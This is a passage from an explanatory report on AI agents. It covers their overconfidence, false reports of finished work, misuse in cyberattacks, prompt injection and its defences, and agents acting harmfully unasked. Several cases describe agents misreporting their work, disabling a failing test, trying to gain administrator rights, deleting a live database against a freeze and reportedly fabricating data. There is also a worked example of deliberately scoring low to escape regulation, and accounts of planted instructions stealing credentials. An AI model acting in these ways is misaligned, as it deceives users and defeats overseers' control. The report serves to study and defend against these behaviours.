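These comparisons are uncertain. GPT-5.2 Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's figures were 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67). Each model's two intervals overlap substantially, and Gemini solved only 22 of the 100 tasks, which leaves few successes to compare. Kaddour and colleagues have strong evidence that all three models were overconfident, but not that agents in general judge better before the work than after it, although all three models did so in this sample.

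Taking a vote among models doesn't make their predictions reliable. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Newer models

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder test. In August the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, as unsolved and gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. The researchers removed those that somebody had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%.

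The result is remarkable for mathematics, but the forecast was very poor. The way the researchers built the list probably makes the forecast look worse than it would on ordinary work. A model that picks problems because its estimates are high will pick many whose estimates are too high, even if its errors average out to zero over all problems. The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful than its probabilities. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though it depends on only nine successes.

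Models are also overconfident on everyday computer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action, and all overestimated them, by 13 points (GLM-5.2) to 38 points (the small Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell.

Agents can also underrate themselves. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents guess their scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed 20 points too high on average, but the newer Opus 5 mostly guessed too low, usually by more than 10 points. It guessed 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. The way of asking may explain part of the change, because Opus 4.8 gave its guess in the same turn as its work and Opus 5 gave its guess in a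 separate turn. Guesses that stay near 80% regardless of performance would also be too high after poor work and too low after excellent work. On one task based on the source code of PHP, a programming language, two models noticed that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Let G be the gain from success, L the loss from failure and p the true chance of success. An attempt then earns, on average,

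p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and the attempt is worth making, when

p > L / (G + L)

When success pays a dollar and failure costs a dollar, attempting a task is profitable on average only if the chance of success is above 50%. When GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed its finished work, it estimated a 73% chance of success, but it succeeded 35% of the time. Its estimate implies an average gain of 46 cents per attempt (0.73 − 0.27), while its actual success rate gives an average loss of 30 cents (0.35 − 0.65). The 76-cent difference equals its overconfidence (0.38) times the two-dollar difference between success and failure.

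Overconfidence doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose success gains one dollar. If failure costs 20 cents, the threshold is 17% and the agent is right to try. If failure costs four dollars, the threshold is 80% and even this agent declines. It decides wrongly only when the threshold lies between its true and believed chances of success, which here means a loss of between about 54 cents and $2.70. An overconfident agent is therefore fairly safe with attempts that risk little and with bets that are plainly terrible.

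An earlier essay, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), separates the profit lost to overconfidence from the profit lost to poor discrimination. It applied the decision rule to the models' estimates on BigCodeBench, with even stakes and tasks adjusted so that each model could solve half. GPT-4.1 was so confident that the rule accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the best threshold for its actual results, 97%, it earned about 10 cents per contract. Perfect self-prediction would have earned 50 cents. Correcting the overconfidence therefore recovered only a fifth of the possible profit, and the other 40 cents were lost to poor discrimination.

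An employer who knows an agent's success rate can correct for its overconfidence without the agent's help. *MarketBench* (2026), which models agents bidding for work, makes the related point that an agent's self-assessment adds little if the employer already knows what it contains. The assessment becomes useful when it adds information about how well this agent fits this task. That depends on discrimination, the agent's ability to distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail.

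### From knowing to acting

A good estimate is useful only if it affects what the agent does. On the KAware benchmark, GPT-5 often called tools that it had correctly judged unnecessary. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether calibration carries over into action in 16 models, most of them open-weight and none newer than the 2025 generation of frontier systems. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and called a subject weak if the model scored below its own median. Each model then got two-part tasks whose parts needed different skills, and it could answer each part, use a tool or pass it to someone else.

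The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of weak-subject parts that the model answered alone and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 60.0% |
| Shown its own scores | 60.5% |
| Shown its scores and told how to use them | 51.4% |
| Outside software decides from the scores | 14.3% |

Showing the models their own scores made no difference. Telling them how to use the scores helped a little, and taking the decision away from them helped far more.

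The last drop is partly built into the measure, because a part that the software passes on can't count as a confident failure, even if whoever receives it also gets it wrong. A fairer test is whether more tasks end well. When the recipient was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller gain. The software also passed on many parts unnecessarily: in 38.7% of cases the model would have managed alone. (The size of the drop is itself uncertain, since Wang reports it as 76% in most places but as 62% in one table.)

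This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models act sensibly on their estimates. But in their contracts, the model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, which made it easy to keep the two consistent. Wang's models had to find the relevant score in the context and apply it without being asked for an estimate, which is closer to real work. Similarly, in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small agents recognised that their search results were useless but kept searching, until a simple rule in the harness counted the useless results and stopped the search.

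### Hopeless tasks and late requests for help

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested eight models on 102 ordinary software repairs with obstacles added. Some obstacles went away if the agent tried again, but six kinds stayed unless a person removed them. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that it did not have permission to change. By the fifth step it had enough information to establish this, but it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its 80-step budget ran out.

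When an obstacle needed a person, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show that it did, after 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs reached the step limit. The models differed a great deal, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reaching the limit and making only 10 or 11 further calls.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a human and told agents to use it for obstacles of this kind. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the number of further calls fell by more than half. Agents could already stop by submitting their work and marking it as unverified, so many of them seem to have needed an explicit sign that giving up was acceptable. But in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a problem that would have cleared on another try. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely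 used the tool until the harness added a reminder of the evidence the model had collected.

Overconfidence may not be the main cause here, because Chen and colleagues did not ask the agents to estimate their chances of success. They blame training that rewards finishing the task. An agent that overrates its next attempt would behave much like one that has learned in training never to stop, but better calibration would help only the first.

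Calling in a person only when an agent's confidence falls below 50% would miss many failures or catch them late, after the agent had used most of its budget. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks and 65% at the end, although only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

Some impossible tasks can be recognised at the start. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates these from traps, in which the obstacle appears only during the work. A check before the agent starts can save a lot of effort on the first kind. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, such a check refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. Each of the seven it missed led to a complete failed run, and failed runs lasted 2.4 times as long as successful ones on average.

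Even when an agent asks for help, the person taking over may not learn enough. In the handovers Chen and colleagues collected, agents nearly always described the obstacle and the help they needed, but 36% left out some of what they had already done or checked.

### False reports of completion

*CURA* also found that a small model often failed by working until it reached its step limit, whereas a stronger one stopped early and wrongly reported success. The second failure is harder for a user to notice.

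Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and used the tool-call records to check which files each agent had opened. All the files fitted in the model's context window, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The table shows results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

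| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

False claims of a complete review matter because the unopened files could contain problems. Agents that made such claims missed defects that the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

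Miscalibration explains a bad forecast better than it explains these false reports. An agent predicting success has to guess, but its record of tool calls already shows which files it has opened. Smyth and colleagues treat false reporting as a propensity and make no claim about intent. The agents had no instruction to hide anything.

False reports are common outside tests too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work. In a separate set of cases in which a user objected and the agent conceded, 69% of the disputed claims overstated success. One agent said it had ensured that a database's tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same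 errors because the agent's code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time, counting only cases that a user caught.

### Does poor self-prediction limit deliberate harm?

The same weakness could hinder an agent that meant to cause harm. Barkan and colleagues argue in their essay that it could make an agent worse at deliberately scoring low on a test and at attempting something risky whose failure people would notice. Their argument concerns only capability, not whether any model would want to do either.

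Suppose that a regulator restricts models that do too well on a test of 100 questions, and that an agent aims to score 40 to stay under the limit without looking suspicious. It thinks it can solve 80 of the questions but can really solve 50, all of them among the 80. It picks 40 of the 80 at random, tries those, and fails everything else on purpose. Only 50 in every 80 of its picks are questions it can solve, so it scores about 25. In general,

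expected score = target × (number it can solve / number it thinks it can solve)

which here is 40 × 50/80 = 25.

The shortfall depends on the random choice of questions. If the agent instead tried the 40 questions it rated itself most likely to solve, and its ranking was perfect, it would solve all 40 and hit the target despite its overconfidence. It falls short because it is overconfident and can't identify which questions it will get wrong.

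Barkan and colleagues simulated this with real estimates from BigCodeBench. They set GPT-4.1's score as the target and the score of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested, as the level that would raise an alarm. Every model fell well below the alarm level, whether or not it could see all the questions in advance. But no model was actually trying to score low. The researchers calculated what would happen if one followed its own estimates. The effect also disappears on a test that the model can solve completely, since it then has no abilities to overrate, so the test has to include questions that are too hard for it. And a low score is only a clue to an evaluator who knows roughly what the model ought to score. (A later section covers how evaluators look for deliberate underperformance.)

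The second case follows from the decision rule. If getting caught is nine times as bad for an agent as success is good, it should act only when its chance of success is above 90%. An agent that believes its chance is 95% when it is really 60% will go ahead, and if people notice every failure, they will catch it 40% of the time. However, the essay's own results weaken this part of the argument, because many language models' estimates were good enough to do better than random choice in a simplified model of agents trying to escape human control.

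### Why the protection may not last

An agent can correct overconfidence without getting any better at telling which tasks it will solve. If the agent in the example learned that it solves only five of every eight questions it expects to solve, it could try 64 of its 80 and score about 40. It might learn this from its own record, from a person who has the data, or from published research in its training text, which now includes several studies reporting that language models overestimate their own abilities.

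Developers can also train agents to estimate their chances of success more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step of a task for stating a confidence close to the eventual result. On recorded runs in two text games and a simulated shop, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that gain is less impressive because a formula using only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three settings. In live play in one of the games, training also reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the agent worse at the task. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

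*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* also points towards improvement. It tested whether models could act on their confidence, rather than asking them to report it, and found that models released since early 2024 were increasingly able to do so on questions of fact and reasoning. Developers have good commercial reasons to continue improving this ability, since an agent that judges its limits accurately wastes less money and asks for help sooner. Training that fixes those problems would also remove whatever protection overconfidence provides.

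Caution can partly substitute for calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made money from its contracts by declining more of them, even though it still overestimated its chances of success. An agent that can wait for a better opportunity loses little by setting a very high threshold for acting, and it can do this without knowing its true success rate. Caution helps only with risky acts. An agent that has to reach a particular score gains nothing by trying fewer questions, since that lowers its score.

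Overconfidence also leads to more attempts. If an agent would gain as much from a harmful act succeeding as it would lose from the act failing, it would not try if it correctly put its chance of success at 35%. It would try if it believed its chance was 73%, and about one attempt in three would succeed. An early failure is a useful warning if people notice it and shut the agent down. But if nobody is monitoring the agent, or if a single success would do lasting damage, people would be safer with an agent that knew its chances were poor.

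## How other people turn an agent to harm

An agent with no harmful aim of its own can still do harm for someone who has one. Its user may direct it to do harm, which is called misuse, or an outsider may plant instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. A model has to refuse its user to resist misuse, but to resist prompt injection it has to keep serving its user and ignore instructions from anyone else.

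Misuse matters most when the agent adds something its user could not have done alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this uplift and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. The hackers built a harness that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, and they stepped in themselves at a few points.

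| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | General direction |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses and tested ways in (1 to 4 hours in one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
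| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2 to 6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Wrote all of them | None |

Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Activity peaked at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. But the campaign still depended heavily on people, who chose the targets, built the harness and made the most consequential decisions, even if each approval took only minutes.

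Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers lied to it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and each small job looked harmless without the rest of the plan. An agent learns about its deployment mainly from its context, which in this case the attackers wrote. The campaign is therefore good evidence of Claude's capability and of how easily a user could mislead it, but weak evidence about whether it would knowingly take part in espionage.

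Claude also often overstated its findings to the hackers and occasionally invented them, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but attackers may not need a better model to get around it. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a criminal's harness retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report.

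Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. Qasim (2025) notes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the company did not release technical data that would let others confirm it.

If the account is right, the agent probably added more labour than skill. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and a state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations anyway. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with other users whom Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of users whom they rated as medium risk. It stood out because its harness chained the techniques together, so that a few people could run many attacks at once.

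### Misuse since then

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each one from 0 to 100 on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify.

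Most of these users wanted help with preparation. The model helped 69% of them develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% (54 users) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, as one would expect if agents are making up for missing skill.

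Attackers used agents in some of the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist, working alone and running Claude on stolen access keys, pursued 42 targets linked to European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. Each new detection used to create more work for attackers, but this kind of automation shifts much of that burden back to defenders.

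Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. An attack's autonomy is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. Autonomy does reduce the human time an attack takes, so some targets that were not worth a skilled hacker's time are now worth attacking with an agent.

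### More flaws found than fixed

Agents have also made it easier to find the software flaws that attackers exploit. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

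These counts show how many flaws were found, not how much harm they caused. Defenders use the same tools, and no one can fix a flaw until someone finds it. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but at that rate, twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited ones, or about 1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws had been fixed, though that share should rise as maintainers work through the reports.

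The software that connects agents to their tools also has security flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens that the firm Alt Security found in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for linking AI assistants to other systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of the dozens it disclosed privately still had no fix in late November.

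Attackers can run the same kind of search. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic banned, which included two undergraduates, used agents to examine the software of network appliances around the clock. The agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group included people with some security training, so the agents probably helped mainly by continuing the search while everyone was away.

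### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, agents run by the security start-up Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). This was authorised testing, under a programme that invites outsiders to find and report weaknesses. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. The material they reached included salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Cathedral's draft report (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

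Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, which held basic user account records and contact details for some customers and partners. Cathedral could not access customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

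Cathedral concluded from the intrusion that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and called it a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

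Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for The Washington Post as an outside expert. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems of a kind that most companies share, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story.

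The 12-hour figure is hard to interpret as a measure of the agents' ability. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the figure may cover only the approach that worked. Cathedral's staff are also security professionals, and there is no comparison with how long they would have needed without the agents, so it is unclear how much the agents added. The case does show that an agent can get around a company's best defences by going through a supplier with weaker ones.

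### Biological design tools

Biologists use specialised software to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones. Some of this software could help someone design a biological weapon, but it is hard to use without training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that agents may reduce the expertise needed by picking the right tool, operating it and explaining the output. Unlike in the espionage campaign, the agent might provide skills the user lacks.

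Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for the research organisation RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, published in June. They first asked the agents 61 questions about which tool suits a given purpose, each with and without a list of answers. Thirty-two were about a tool's function in isolation. The other 29 described a goal that carried some risk, as a person with a harmful plan but little technical knowledge might.

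Many of the models scored around 80% on the isolated questions. All of them did worse on the scenarios, partly because the models with private weights often refused to answer or a filter blocked their answers. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse, so refusals don't explain the whole drop. The scenarios also used different questions from the isolated set, so their difficulty may have differed too.

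The researchers then had agents operate two high-risk tools. EVEscape predicts which mutations might help a virus avoid the immune system, and ESM3 designs new proteins. The tasks were deliberately simple. The agent had to reproduce calculations from a published paper using EVEscape, and run ESM3 correctly to obtain one candidate design. Agents could do both tasks, but most could not do them consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unsupervised.

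More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. The researchers did no laboratory work and did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function. They also had no comparison group working without an agent, so the study measures whether agents can take the first steps, but it doesn't measure how much further a novice would get with one.

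In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every agent tested outperformed the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. The agents did well where published knowledge and standard protocols were enough, and less well on a task that required new reasoning. But computer-based tasks don't include growing, testing and handling organisms, where a novice would probably have the most trouble.

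The real cases that Anthropic has published involve people who already had the relevant expertise. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu experiments. Filters blocked the riskiest requests on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be limited and mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

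Refusals by one company's model also offer limited protection, because they prevent uplift only if the user has no comparable model to turn to. In a third case, the operators of a research platform sent other companies' more permissive models requests that Claude would refuse.

### Why planted instructions work

The second route to harm is through tool results, and it does not need a malicious user. Because the harness adds every tool result to the context, the model receives the user's request, the standing instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label the parts, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to obey text labelled as coming from the user, but other text can still influence what it does.

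Databases used to have a similar weakness: text typed into a form could be read as a command. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It also can't ignore all instructions in what it reads, because users often want it to follow them, for example when they ask it to install a program according to the guide.

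Suppose Nadia asks an agent to arrange a dinner for her book club. The agent can read her private calendar, look at restaurants' web pages and send email. One restaurant has put a line on its page asking any visiting AI assistant to send it the user's plans for the month. If the agent complies, the restaurant learns Nadia's plans, although she never asked the agent to share them and may never see the line. Removing any one of the agent's three abilities would prevent this.

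| What Nadia removes | Result |
|---|---|
| Access to her calendar | The agent may write to the restaurant, but has nothing private to tell it |
| Access to pages that strangers write | The instruction never reaches the agent |
| Every way of sending data out | The agent may try to comply, but her plans stay where they are |

Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Each is useful, and many agents have all three. A way to send data out is easy to overlook. Opening a web page sends its address to the site that hosts it, and the address can contain data, so an agent with only a browser may be able to send information out.

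In November 2025 Willison described an attack that the security firm PromptArmor had demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions that a human reader would not notice. The agent collected passwords and code from the user's project and sent them to an outside site. Two restrictions failed to stop it. One barred its file-reading tool from opening a protected file, but the agent read it with a different tool. The other limited which sites the agent could visit, but the default list included one where anybody can record incoming data. Google listed this kind of leak as a known issue that it was working on.

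Criminals have since used prompt injection for profit. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed. The system handed over its credentials, including keys to several companies' models. The attacker used the stolen keys to run further attacks, and tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker hoped to access an unreleased Claude model but never did. The planted text got a system with legitimate access to do the stealing, which the attacker's ordinary hacking skills had not achieved.

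### How often attacks succeed

A single success rate can be misleading because an attacker can usually try again. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, November 2025) gives results from a set of strong attacks developed by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows how often at least one attack worked.

| Model, with reasoning | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
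| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, the formula gives a success rate of 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% after a hundred, far above it. The model evidently resists attack much better in some situations than in others, so repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts. They still raise the success rate from 5% with one attempt to almost two in three with a hundred.

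These models are a year old, and newer ones probably resist the same attacks better. The rates also depend on who designs the attacks, and Gray Swan's were unusually strong. Ordinary web pages contain no attacks, so the rates show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often users are harmed.

### Poisoned memories and skills

An instruction on a web page normally affects one session. If the agent copies it into a memory file, the harness may load it again in later sessions, even after the page has gone. *AgentPoison* (2024) tested attacks on agents that look up past examples in a memory or a knowledge base. Altering fewer than 0.1% of the entries gave an average success rate of at least 80% and reduced the agents' ordinary performance by 1% or less. The attack worked only when the user's request contained particular wording that caused the agent to retrieve the poisoned entries,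 so a user who tested the agent on normal requests would not have noticed the attack.

Skills are a harder case, because a skill is meant to be a set of instructions. A model that has learned to distrust commands on web pages still has to follow the commands in a skill, or the skill is useless. In *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark of harmful instructions hidden in skill files, attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models. The best protection is probably to check where a skill came from before installing it, as with any other software. (Planted text can also make an agent pass the text on to other agents, which the section on self-copying takes up.)

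### Training and filters

Developers' most direct defence is to train models to ignore planted instructions. They can also add filters, which are separate programs that check what the agent reads for suspicious text or what it does for suspicious actions. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, 2025). By November 2025, a newer model with better safeguards had reduced the rate to about 1%, even against an attacker that adapted its attempts. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) still describes 1% as a meaningful risk. An agent that reads thousands of pages a day for many users gives attackers many chances.

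A low published attack success rate is good evidence for a defence only if the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which had mostly used fixed attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

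Both kinds of defence can make an agent less useful. If a filter blocks anything that looks like an instruction, the agent can't follow the installation guide its user pointed it to. If the filter lets such text through, it still has to solve the original problem of distinguishing legitimate instructions from planted ones.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool the model, and to design the harness to limit the harm when they do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

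1. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model reads the text and returns the fact. This model has no tools.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against security rules before running it.

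For Nadia's dinner, the program might look up each restaurant's opening hours, compare them with her calendar and email a suggestion to the book club. Only the second model reads the restaurant's planted line, and that model cannot send email. Even if it follows the line and returns something other than the opening hours, the program has no step that sends her calendar to the restaurant. A rule can also block the program from sending calendar data to anyone outside the club.

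On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that contain planted instructions, an agent using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Seven percentage points is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee that does not depend on the model's judgment, particularly when adaptive attacks have broken so many filters.

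However, the guarantee covers only which actions the agent takes and where data may go, not whether the data is true. The restaurant could still mislead the book club about its opening hours. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and if the rules are too strict, the agent will keep asking its user for permission until the user starts approving requests without reading them.

CaMeL also suits some jobs much better than others. It needs a plan before the agent has read anything, which is easy when arranging a dinner but hard when fixing a bug whose cause is unknown. A coding agent decides what to do next after reading an error message, and often changes its plan entirely. Agents are useful largely because results can change their next action, but this also lets a stranger's text influence them. For such work, Willison recommends limiting the damage instead, by letting a coding agent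 see only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

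## Harmful actions that nobody asked for

An agent can also do harm when its user means well and no outsider has interfered. It may misunderstand its situation, for example by mistaking a live database for a test copy. It may carry out its task in ways that its user has forbidden or would obviously forbid. Or it may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, such as keeping itself running.

### Telling the causes apart

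An agent could delete the same file for any of these reasons, so the action alone rarely shows which one was behind it. Asking the agent helps only a little, since its account may not reflect what led to the action. A better method is to go back to just before the action, change one thing in the context, and run the agent again.

| Change to the context | Mistake | Forbidden means | Another goal |
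|---|---|---|---|
| State the true facts | It stops | It continues | It continues |
| Offer an honest way to finish or quit | It may continue | It stops | It continues |
| Withdraw the task | It stops | It stops | It continues |

These patterns are idealised. Two causes can operate at once, and an agent with a hidden goal might behave well in every row if it recognised that it was being tested.

### Two deleted databases

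In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a Replit agent that builds programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and a freeze on all changes was in force. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had access to the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate development databases from live ones.

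When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when database queries came back empty. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin also accused it of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the loss. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit then separated the two kinds of database and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

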